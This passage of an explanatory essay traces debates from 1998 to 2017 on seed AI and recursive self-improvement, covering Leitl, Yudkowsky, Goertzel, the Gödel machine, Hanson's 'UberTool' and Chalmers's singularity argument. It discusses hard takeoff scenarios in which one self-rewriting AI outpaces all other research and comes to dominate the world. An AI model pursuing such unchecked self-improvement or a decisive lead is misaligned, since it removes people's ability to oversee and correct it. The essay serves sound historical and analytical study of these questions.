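His case for plateaus also rested on the need for better hardware and on the claim that a single ability cannot improve very far alone, because improving it eventually calls for more complexity than some other ability can handle. Brown was more careful than either Hanson or Yudkowsky about the difficulty of later steps. He wrote that an AI that makes itself 1% more intelligent has learned nothing about the next 1%, which might be 10% harder or no harder at all, and that the only way to find out is to try.

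### Leitl, Vinge and the limits of programmers

Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, replied to Brown that complexity does not require engineers (Leitl 1998). He pointed out that living organisms are far more complex and robust than anything people have made, and nobody designed them. He thought a genetic algorithm, which breeds new designs from the best of the old ones, could work the same way if it had a fast enough simulator. He imagined a population of a few thousand designs and about one generation a second. He also thought Brown had exaggerated the hardware problem, because a computer built as a three-dimensional block of identical simple cells needs little design beyond the cell itself, the power supply, the cooling and the connections to the outside.

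This view was a problem for Yudkowsky's plan. In 1999 Leitl wrote that AI coded by people "will never become relevant". He thought programmers should supply the starting conditions and a kind of program that evolves well, and then let intelligence emerge. In 2002 he added that every programmer has a limit to the complexity of the systems they can build, and that a team's limit is not much higher than one person's. Samantha Atkins quoted the remark on another mailing list and replied that a good architect can divide a system into parts that are each simple enough to build. She answered "So we do a seed" to the claim that people could not write a whole general intelligence explicitly.

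Yudkowsky objected to evolving whole AIs because it would take too much computing power. Evolution needs a population, and a thousand competing seed AIs need a thousand times the computing power of one. With computing power doubling every eighteen months, that increase would take fifteen years. He planned to evolve only small components. Leitl's method would have moved most of the work of building an AI from programmers to computers, and the starting design might still have been small.

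Vinge, whose forecast had started the debate, also worried about complexity. In September 1998 he ranked possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it "really foolish" to bet at that stage. The most likely, he thought, was a very sudden rise of superhuman intelligence from systems made of many small, distributed parts. The second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage complexity. Slower routes, such as enhancing human intelligence, came after that. Vinge gave no probabilities, but his top two outcomes both put the main difficulty before any rise begins.

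### The seed gets bigger

Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to describe the seed as a much larger project. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that it would take a tremendous amount of original coding and architectural design, and that no single project with realistic funding could write a whole mind. The plan was to publish the core as open-source software and build an industry around it, with a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005.

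A note added later described much of the plan as obsolete. Better understanding of seed AI might let a private research team do the job with fewer resources. These changes were based on little cost estimation. In November 1998, Leitl had asked how Yudkowsky would build a transhuman intelligence for a price that started at about a billion dollars. Yudkowsky called the figure "Pure Intuitive", based on the number of programmers and the amount of time the design seemed to need.

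Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, gave a more concrete account of the work (the initials stand for "General Intelligence and Seed AI"). The early goals are modest. Programmers write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, and then delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept would be useful, to see whether the AI forms it again. Later the AI has to form the concept "three", and eventually "number", which Yudkowsky expected to be extremely difficult. The whole project has three stages:

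1. People build a general intelligence, while simple self-modification like EURISKO's runs in the background.
2. The AI uses its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrites itself in machine code.
3. The AI's skills, especially in design, rise to human level, or it gets more hardware, until it can continue without people.

In the third stage, the remaining work "begins to look more like teaching and less like programming". Yudkowsky thought this stage might need more human input than the first two and still go faster, because the input would be at a higher level. He added that a cautious forecaster should assume human-style intelligence will come only in this stage, after a great deal of work.

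The same message defined a "hard takeoff" as an increase in intelligence that needs no significant further human input and continues until the AI is well past human level. By this definition, an AI can edit its own code without having taken off. Yudkowsky said he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he did not know whether they were necessary, so he could not rule out an earlier takeoff.

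The following year, Yudkowsky (2002) set out the theory behind the larger seed in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, arguing that intelligence has no single underlying principle. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain everything, as an equation can in physics. He compared the mind to a body, in which a heart is useless without lungs and blood vessels. He described five levels of organisation: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

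According to the paper, an AI might nevertheless start small because people can plan ahead and evolution cannot. Evolution built a great deal of complex machinery before it produced general intelligence. People can plan the whole system in advance and build a crude version of every part. The result would be a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. But even a primitive mind would not have a simple architecture. Yudkowsky warned that the problem of AI is always harder than it looks, even to someone who has allowed for this.

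In February 2002 Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it able to improve itself, and 10% into making it "Friendly", or reliably benevolent. These figures cover only the seed, not the work that follows it. He expected self-improvement to be a small part of building the seed, although the term "seed AI" suggests it is the main part.

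### What an AI would have to learn before it could rewrite itself

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs would eventually redesign themselves, but disagreed about when they could start. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) described an attempt to design and build a general AI at the company Webmind between 1997 and 2000. A successor called Novamente was under way by 2002.

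That February, Goertzel distinguished three kinds of self-modification by analogy with the brain. An ordinary human brain has fixed low-level learning methods but can learn better high-level ones. A more flexible brain could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals. The most flexible brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with something entirely different.

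Yudkowsky used the term "weak self-improvement" for a process of constant power working on a growing store of material. In human culture, for example, each generation adds knowledge that makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the brain stays the same. Strong self-improvement is recursive, meaning that the process also improves itself. Yudkowsky noted that weak self-improvement has historically been roughly exponential, but warned against assuming the same of strong self-improvement, which could be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

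The mathematician Christian Szegedy doubted that anyone could make the distinction precise. He pointed out that almost all reasonably complex computing systems can carry out the same computations, so they differ only in efficiency. To prove that one kind of self-modification is better than another, someone would have to choose the tasks, define a measure, and show that one system cannot do those tasks as efficiently as the other. That last step is extremely hard. The distinction is still useful to engineers, but it doesn't measure how much an AI gains when it can edit its lowest level.

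In Goertzel's own plan, Novamente would start by rewriting its "schemas", small programs in a simpler language that controlled its thinking, rather than its C++ source code. In the first version, schemas would run about a hundred times slower than C++, and the team hoped to reduce that to about ten times. Goertzel thought the slowdown was worth it because using schemas kept the complexity manageable. Leitl considered the plan a mistake because he thought that getting a self-improving system started would need more computing power, not less.

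In June 2002 Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about whether an AI would learn to rewrite its own code before it understood human language. Yudkowsky expected code to come first, because an AI can run experiments on code very quickly, find its own solutions, and check whether they work without knowing about the outside world. Goertzel thought that making intelligent, goal-directed changes to its own code would be harder for an AI than language. He argued that language takes broad knowledge but mostly simple reasoning, while programming takes complicated reasoning and most people cannot do it.

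Goertzel also emphasised that people learn such skills from one another. Mathematicians state few of their strategies outright in their books, and students pick them up by reading proofs and asking questions. Programmers learn by reading other people's code and working with experienced colleagues. An AI without that help would have to work out all of its own methods, which would be much slower.

If Goertzel was right, an AI would need to learn a great deal from people before it could redesign itself, and most of the progress to human level would come before the self-improvement loop began. He was still optimistic about the rest, and expected the step from deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence to take years, not hours. Neither man had a working system to test which skill came first.

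### The Gödel machine

A different kind of seed appeared in 2003, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design of the Gödel machine. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes the machine as a rigorous specification for an AI that recursively improves itself. It works as follows:

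1. Programmers write an initial program that acts in the world and also searches for proofs. They supply axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, what they know of the environment, and a utility function, which is the score that the machine has to maximise.
2. The proof searcher looks for a theorem about a particular rewrite of the machine's code. The theorem must show that making the rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than keeping the current program and continuing to search.
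3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. It can change any part of its software, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in the second step includes the option of waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every rewrite the machine makes is optimal in the sense that, given the axioms, waiting would not have a better expected result. The machine cannot get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one, as long as the axioms are true and consistent.

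The design is complete in a way that *Coding a Transhuman AI* never was. Nobody has to work out how the machine will form symbols or come to understand architecture, because it can adopt any method it can prove useful. But almost all the practical difficulty remains.

Part of the difficulty is the search for proofs. Schmidhuber's basic method tries out programs that generate proofs and gives shorter programs more time. If nothing is known in advance about which programs are promising, each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program 100 bits long, or about thirteen characters of text, gets roughly one part in 10³⁰ of the total. If it needs a million steps to produce its proof, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would take about 40 billion years to finish it. A useful proof about an entire AI would probably take a much longer program. The machine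 can replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but the original searcher has to find the proof that justifies the first replacement.

The demand for proof is also a problem, because proving that a rewrite will help requires axioms that describe the machine's environment well enough to predict the results. People can write such axioms for a program that sorts numbers, but nobody knows how to write them for an AI that does scientific research or deals with people. Gödel's work also implies that some true statements can't be proved within a given system of axioms, so the machine has to ignore any good rewrite whose benefit it can't prove. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, named after the original, tested its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

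Programmers can shorten the search by supplying theorems, favouring kinds of proof that have worked before, or starting with a capable problem-solver. But to do this well, they need to know which changes make an AI more intelligent, and the machine was supposed to discover that.

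## 2008 to 2013: Hanson and Yudkowsky on a few insights or many

Ten years after their mailing-list exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. Yudkowsky now expected that a single AI would go from stupid to far more capable than anything else on Earth within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected rapid change. He had estimated from the history of economic growth that the next great change might leave the world economy doubling every month to every year, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

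Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about architecture. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to be forecasting that an AI with a bad architecture would take an eternity to improve itself, while one with a good architecture would take days. Yudkowsky said this was a major route, but not the only one he had in mind. On that route, nearly all the difficulty is in finding the architecture. Hanson thought most of the difficulty was in a huge number of details that no architecture supplies.

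### Where sudden gains could come from

Yudkowsky thought of research as a search through possible designs. Its speed depends on how many good improvements are close to the current design, how much computing power the searcher has, and how well the searcher uses it. Yudkowsky (2008) explained in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* how such a search could speed up abruptly.

In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible. Farming kept people in one place, so they could trade regularly. Trade led to records of debts, which led to writing. Yudkowsky guessed that human intelligence arose in a similar way, as a better ability to model other minds led to language, language led to politics, and politics favoured cleverness.

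A cycle feeds the output of a process back in as its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. At a *k* of 0.9994, any burst of radiation dies away. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. With the 57th layer in place and the last control rod far enough out, *k* was 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction after 28 minutes. Those fourteen doublings increased the radiation by a factor of about 16,000, though *k* was only about 0.1% higher than the 0.9994 at which a burst dies away.

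An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. Creatures might evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They might collect enough of these special rules to get by without ever evolving general addition, but anyone who understands addition needs none of the rules. Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to jump once the AI could do AI theory, because it could then look for insights into its own design.

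These examples show that steady effort can have sudden results, but not that a sudden gain would stay inside one project. Writing appeared thousands of years after farming, and whole societies took part in the steps between them. A reader called Tyrrell pointed out that Fermi could predict the critical layer because he had a powerful theory of what was happening in the pile. Nobody had such a theory for AI. Yudkowsky himself noted that a program cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so self-improvement would be less regular than a chain reaction.

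### A loop with no fixed part

Yudkowsky put the most weight on recursion. He argued that so far, the process doing the designing has stayed almost the same while its products improved. Cats did not redesign the natural selection that produced them, and science has not rewired the human brains that produced it. Sex is one of a few exceptions, because it changed how selection works by recombining genes. An AI that rewrites itself would have no such fixed part.

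| Level | In human history | In an AI that rewrites itself |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later the AI |
| The mind's basic algorithms | Brain circuitry, roughly constant for 10,000 years | Code that the AI can change |
| Knowledge of how to find things out | Science, mathematics | The same |
| Other knowledge | How gravity works | The same |
| Particular tasks | Building a bridge | Also includes improving the AI's own algorithms |

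Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. If the AI finds a better one, it can install that algorithm in itself and do its next task with a better memory.

An economy also feeds its output back in when it improves its tools, and Yudkowsky agreed that human technology compounds. Suppose a $100 bond pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $300 over thirty years, while an owner who buys more bonds with it earns about $1,645. Reinvestment replaces linear growth, *y* = *mt*, with exponential growth, *y′* = *my*. But better tools don't change human brains, as Yudkowsky had argued in 1998. He still thought that if the brains improved too, progress should either die out quickly or explode, because anything in between would require returns to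 diminish at exactly the right rate.

That is true only of steady exponential growth, since progress can slow without stopping if returns to research are below 1. But Yudkowsky now also argued from history. Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, had improved brains at a steady or rising pace. Brains that stayed the same had then improved technology exponentially. He thought it would be strange if joining these two processes in a loop produced progress that looked moderate to people.

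Yudkowsky allowed one exception, that intelligent designers might make the easy improvements first and then slow down, even though blind evolution had not. Hanson had raised this objection in 1998. Yudkowsky thought it contrived, because the people who made it never explained why the easy improvements should run out near human level and not far above it. That is a good reply to anyone who expects progress to halt at human level, but it has less force against someone who expects each step to be harder than the last all the way up.

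Hanson tried to test the theory against the past. If changes to the designing process matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in the rate of growth. He listed five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought that perhaps two of them fitted the theory. The three great accelerations in human history came with the first humans, farming and industry, and seemed similar in size. Farming did not change how people think, and Hanson thought it implausible that writing had caused the acceleration that came with farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming.

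Yudkowsky answered that he was talking about how fast good designs appear, while Hanson was counting populations and production. In his example, a new kind of wolf that hunted 20% better but used 10% more energy could leave fewer wolves, because the supply of prey is fixed. This is a fair objection to Hanson's measure, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory with few predictions anyone could check. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he should have some other data to connect them to.

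Hanson also argued, without relying on the fossils, that a system's ability to change its own design does not mean it can improve it. EURISKO could edit its own control loop, but every edit it made introduced bugs.

### Details, and a world that shares them

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company plans to keep the tools secret, improve them repeatedly, and emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

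Hanson doubted this because he thought useful things depend on many small innovations. In 2010 he compared minds to cities. He estimated that real estate in and around New York accounted for more than 30% of the value of real estate in the developed world in 2002, so a theory of how to design better cities would be worth trillions of dollars. Yet nobody fears that a team of geniuses will find such a theory and take over the world. Hanson thought that cities, like minds, work because many details are right, and that their parts depend on one another too much for anyone to redesign them all at once.

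The comparison leaves out that AI designers can copy a program and test a thousand versions of it, which nobody can do with New York. But Yudkowsky could not consistently claim that minds are simple, because he had argued in 2002 that intelligence has no single underlying principle. He and Hanson disagreed about whether the important insights were few enough for one team, or one AI, to find them all.

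The number of insights needed also affects how far ahead a leading project can get. The best competitor can be far ahead of the rest if a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, but competitors will be closer together if it depends on thousands of small ones, and leaks, shared standards and trade bring them closer still. Hanson thought this was why farming and industry had been less lopsided than the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all others.

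Yudkowsky accepted the arithmetic for ordinary companies. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a 50% increase in its own productivity speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. To advance faster than the rest of the world, a project would have to do nearly all of the world's relevant research itself. Hanson thought no lone project could do that, while Yudkowsky thought an AI that could do the research was the one exception.

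He also doubted that AIs would trade improvements as easily as companies do. Two AIs that run the same code and see the same apple will form separate concepts of it, and neither can simply read the other's. Sharing concepts is much harder between different architectures. He said that AI researchers in 2008 could download databases of examples but could not buy ready-made thoughts to plug into a new system. This is a good argument about trading thoughts, but companies can also trade data, finished programs and published methods, which may be enough for Hanson's purposes.

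### Engelbart's tools

Douglas Engelbart had come closest to running an UberTool. In 1962 he proposed using computers to help people think, including about how to build better computer tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with hypertext, video conferencing and on-screen text editing. Engelbart understood computers, the most powerful invention of the century, better than almost anyone, and he was using them to improve computers. But his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

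Hanson thought that tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.

Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. Suppose Engelbart expected easy cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%. Most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a mouse doesn't improve. The same is true of inventing better computer tools. If each gain in productivity leads to another a tenth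 as large, an initial gain of 20% levels off at about 22%. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome might have been different if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky had suggested that modern computers made people 10% more productive at designing computer tools. Hanson found it hard to believe that the gain was so small, and Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the part of the gain that goes into making still better tools. Neither of them had measured the gain. Another reader argued that Engelbart's plan had worked, though for the whole world and not for one team, because nobody could design a modern chip without the computers that earlier chips made possible. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that computer mice did take over the world, but in a slow, broad cascade that became part of ordinary economic growth.

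The case is good evidence that a few insights about tools do not let a small team get ahead of everyone else, but it is poor evidence about AI, because Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected this result whenever human brains do the inventing. They would have made different predictions about a system that does its own inventing, and in 2008 the closest thing to such a system was still EURISKO.

### "I Heart Cyc"

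Yudkowsky thought Lenat's EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but wrote that Lenat had then wasted his life on Cyc. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson replied that anyone who thought so highly of EURISKO should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. "Sooner or later, someone has to bite the Content bullet," Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993.

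If Lenat was right, a brilliant new architecture would not produce a sudden rise in intelligence, because the new system would still have to acquire the content. Hanson thought Cyc had the largest and best integrated store of common sense, and he expected serious AI projects to import it. He did not think this made human-level AI likely soon, because even Cyc seemed to contain only a small fraction of what people know.

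Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English word in a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as well as before. Cyc might still understand "four", but its statements about Paris would become strings that refer to other strings. A chimpanzee's brain is hugely more sophisticated than Cyc, he added, but a chimpanzee trained to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in order still won't know where France is governed from.

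Hanson answered that replacing all of a person's words would also destroy their ability to hold a conversation, so the test would count against people too. He thought researchers should develop whatever weak abilities were most likely to lead to stronger ones. Answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best place to start.

The random-letters test identifies a real weakness in Cyc, since its symbols had no connection to sight, action or anything else outside the system. But the defence of Cyc combined the claim that an AI needs an enormous amount of content with the claim that people should start by typing it in. Yudkowsky objects mostly to the typing, so content could still be most of the work of building an AI.

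Hanson also made a forecast that separates the two claims. When a reader asked why an AI would bother with Cyc if it could read Wikipedia and the web, Hanson said that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. This was wrong. When MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use, it was still a specialised product. The systems that later acquired broad knowledge got it by training on ordinary text. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Lenat had said, but nobody had to enter it by hand.

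### Returns on reinvested thought

Five years after the debate, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the question so that it could be answered with evidence. A system can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. He asked how large the returns are when it reinvests these gains. He again used *k*, as a metaphor, for the size of the returns, and described three possible outcomes.

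The pessimistic case is an "intelligence fizzle", with *k* below 1. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If self-improvement works the same way, an AI that invests work *w* gets back only log(*w*). With *w* = 1,000, the return is about 6.91. If the AI adds that to its original investment and tries again, the return is still only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

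With *k* slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". AIs join the world economy and gradually do more of its research. Growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though he said Hanson had not confirmed it.

In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns also come quickly. Fermi's reactor in Chicago shows why the second condition matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons came out late, from the decay of what the fission left behind. The reaction could not sustain itself without these late neutrons, so it doubled only every two minutes. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k* of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Waiting for a new chip factory before each improvement would slow an AI in a similar way, but an AI that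 can rewrite its software or rent more computers does not have to wait.

A single *k* can't describe everything that matters. A system might get excellent returns on improving its code and poor ones on improving its choice of experiments. Hanson had raised the same doubt in 2008, when he asked whether one measure of "smarts" could sum up the abilities of very different AIs. Yudkowsky, who did not claim to have a finished theory, proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which historical observations would prove those curves wrong.

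### The evidence from human evolution

For Yudkowsky, the most important evidence was the evolution of human intelligence. He argued as follows:

1. Natural selection worked on the brains of human ancestors with roughly constant strength, and without any insight.
2. If better brains had become exponentially harder to find, each stage of human evolution would have taken much longer than the one before.
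3. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
4. The search for better brains therefore did not meet steeply diminishing returns on the way to human level.

The usual dates support the third step. *Australopithecus* appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the two intervals are similar in length.

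A human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Humans share around 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees, and the two lineages separated only a few million years ago. So getting from something like a chimpanzee to a species that builds nuclear reactors did not take a hundred times the computing power or a thousand times as many genes. Yudkowsky took this as further, though weak, evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few last changes to a design make it far more powerful.

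The argument has several weak points, some of which Yudkowsky raised himself. He thought sexual selection might have made selection stronger over time, in which case the later stages could have been harder without taking longer. A reader suggested that conditions may have favoured intelligence only for a time, and that people notice this stretch of evolution because it produced them. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called his summary of the fossil record "incredibly oversimplified".

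It is also hard to say how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees is due to better brains. *Homo sapiens* lived for most of its history without farming, writing or cities. A person who grew up without language or teaching would not build a reactor either. If the decisive change was that people became able to pass on what they learned, a small change in the brain allowed a vast accumulation of content. That reading fits the evidence from DNA and brain size just as well, and it is consistent with Hanson's view that most of the work lies in accumulating content.

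Even if every step of the argument holds, the evidence stops at human level. It shows that evolution's blind search met no barrier between the ape brain and the human brain, which is a good reason to doubt that there is one just above human level. It can't show how hard the next step is, and it includes no data on minds that redesign themselves, since no human ancestor did that.

Yudkowsky also thought that larger minds would have an advantage over larger groups. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one person, but they cannot do a person's work. By analogy, one enormous mind that had read every paper in a field might do far better than a thousand scientists who have to communicate in words. He acknowledged, however, that nobody has ever compared a hundred people with a single mind fifty times the size of a human one.

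### Chess and chips

In chess, effort and results can both be measured. During the 2008 debate, Michael Vassar observed that human players seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they spend studying, while a search program needs exponentially more computing time for the same gains. The program needs so much more time because the number of positions multiplies with each move it looks ahead. If each position allows about 35 moves, each further move means examining 35 times as many positions, or about six times as many with the best standard shortcuts.

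Yudkowsky did not find the difference surprising, because Deep Blue searched through the moves, while Kasparov had learned the regularities of the game and could ignore most moves. The returns on extra effort therefore depend on the method, and an AI with poor returns can improve them by finding a better method. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make a system somewhere between Deep Blue and Kasparov search for improvements ten times as fast.

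This is evidence against assuming that one program's poor returns hold for all programs. It is only weak evidence about how hard it is to invent the better method, because in chess people did the inventing. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale, so the same program can seem to have poor returns or good ones. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

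Chess programs went well past the best human players, so human level is not a natural limit in every field. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself as many times as needed. A redesigned mind can't be scored as quickly or with as much certainty.

Chips are a closer comparison to self-improving AI, because computers help design the next generation of computers. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued in 1998 about why this had not made progress accelerate. In 2008 Yudkowsky added that it would be odd to expect the same steady doubling once the computers being improved were also doing the research.

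Suppose the chip designers were programs that thought twice as fast each time computer speed doubled. Suppose also that every doubling took eighteen months of thinking at the original speed. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the infinite series would be over in three years. If each doubling needed twice as much thinking as the last, every one would take eighteen months. If each needed three times as much, the second would take 27 months and the third about 40.

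The historical record does not show which of these is closest to the truth. Chips improved at a steady pace while the industry spent more and more on each generation, so steady progress is compatible with fast-rising difficulty. Estimating what faster designers would achieve would require knowing how much the research effort had grown and how much of the delay came from building factories, which faster thinking would not speed up. Even then, the estimate would be about chips and not about the algorithms of a mind.

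### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky said which outcomes would count against him. Hanson and Yudkowsky had reached this point by early December 2008, when he listed three things that should not happen if he was right:

- An AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that does little to modify itself up to human level and then somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding its own workings or exploding.
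- Many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, and together bring about fast exponential growth across the whole economy, although none of them is more capable than a person.

Yudkowsky added that programmers smoothly improving an AI to merely average human ability would count somewhat against his view. He also said he might have to drop his theory of optimisation if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data well.

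Hanson accepted that architecture can affect how fast a system grows, but he found it hard to believe that people would soon find one that made so large a difference. He was also waiting for a detailed argument that an AI could double its abilities in about an hour. In general, he wanted people to show that new theories worked on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future, because it is far too easy to invent theories about things nobody can check.

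The two debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. They argued over whether the first to reach an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He saw no good reason to think they are large, but granted that if they are, and only a redesigned mind can use them, a team that found one might build an AI that finds the rest faster than all other researchers combined.

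Yudkowsky had already questioned the demand for familiar cases. He asked which well-tested theory would have predicted, before there were any people, what human intelligence would do. Hanson conceded that an observer then might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

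## 2010 to 2017: does the step from human-level to superhuman AI follow?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about how fast AI would pass human level and whether one project would get far ahead. In 1998, More had questioned whether human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI quickly or automatically, but this doubt had received less attention. It applies to two separate claims: that people or machines can get from human level to well above it at all, and that they can do so soon. A good objection to the second claim may not be an objection to the first.

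### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers wanted opponents to be able to say exactly where they disagreed. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

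1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not predict a rise within days or weeks. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. If "defeater" covered everything that could prevent superhuman AI, the conclusion would be trivial.

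Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with two arguments. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. The brain also seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it (simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour). Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

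### Extendible methods

The second premise depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI will be extendible. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition.

Machine learning can probably be extended beyond human level, because someone who has reached that level with a learning algorithm can look for a better algorithm or let the existing one learn for longer. Brain emulation may not be extendible in this way. A better emulation is a more faithful copy of a particular brain, and even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence but can't easily be extended, since, as Chalmers remarked, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

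Chalmers thought emulation would still help, because emulated researchers running on fast computers could look for an extendible method. But they would only be starting on the problem of designing intelligence, because the years of work on brain scanners would not have taught anyone how to design a better mind. In that case More's critics would be wrong to expect an automatic rise, even if the emulations eventually achieved one.

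The word "easily" obscures part of the dispute. Nearly every program can be improved, which is good evidence that people could take one step past human level, but much weaker evidence that the same method would work for the next fifty steps.

### Do better designers make proportionately better designs?

The third premise needs those further steps. It restates Good's argument as a chain in which each system designs a more capable one. If each system is 10% more capable than the one before, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as capable as the original designers.

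Chalmers identified the crucial assumption as a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superhuman AI. An argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, so the scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

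A reader may doubt that any such scale exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, argues against ranking minds on a single line, because a very capable AI may still fail at tasks that seem easy. Chalmers had anticipated this objection and restated the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. If people can write a program that is better at programming than they are, and each gain in programming ability brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to create better programmers, then programming ability will explode. Whether other abilities also explode depends on whether they improve along with programming, and a system might become a brilliant programmer without getting any better at biology.

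Chalmers considered several ways in which the chain could fail:

- Human intelligence might be close to the highest possible. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit so recently.
- More intelligent systems might be possible but beyond people's ability to create. Chalmers answered with the reasons for expecting people to emulate brains and then improve on them.
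- Small changes might lead only to a local peak, a design that no small change improves. Chalmers replied that designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, and that a designer who sees a better region some distance away can jump to it.
- Returns might diminish. Chalmers considered this perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind.

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continues forever, the total gain is only about 21%, so the process would never reach AI++ by this route, however fast or long it ran.

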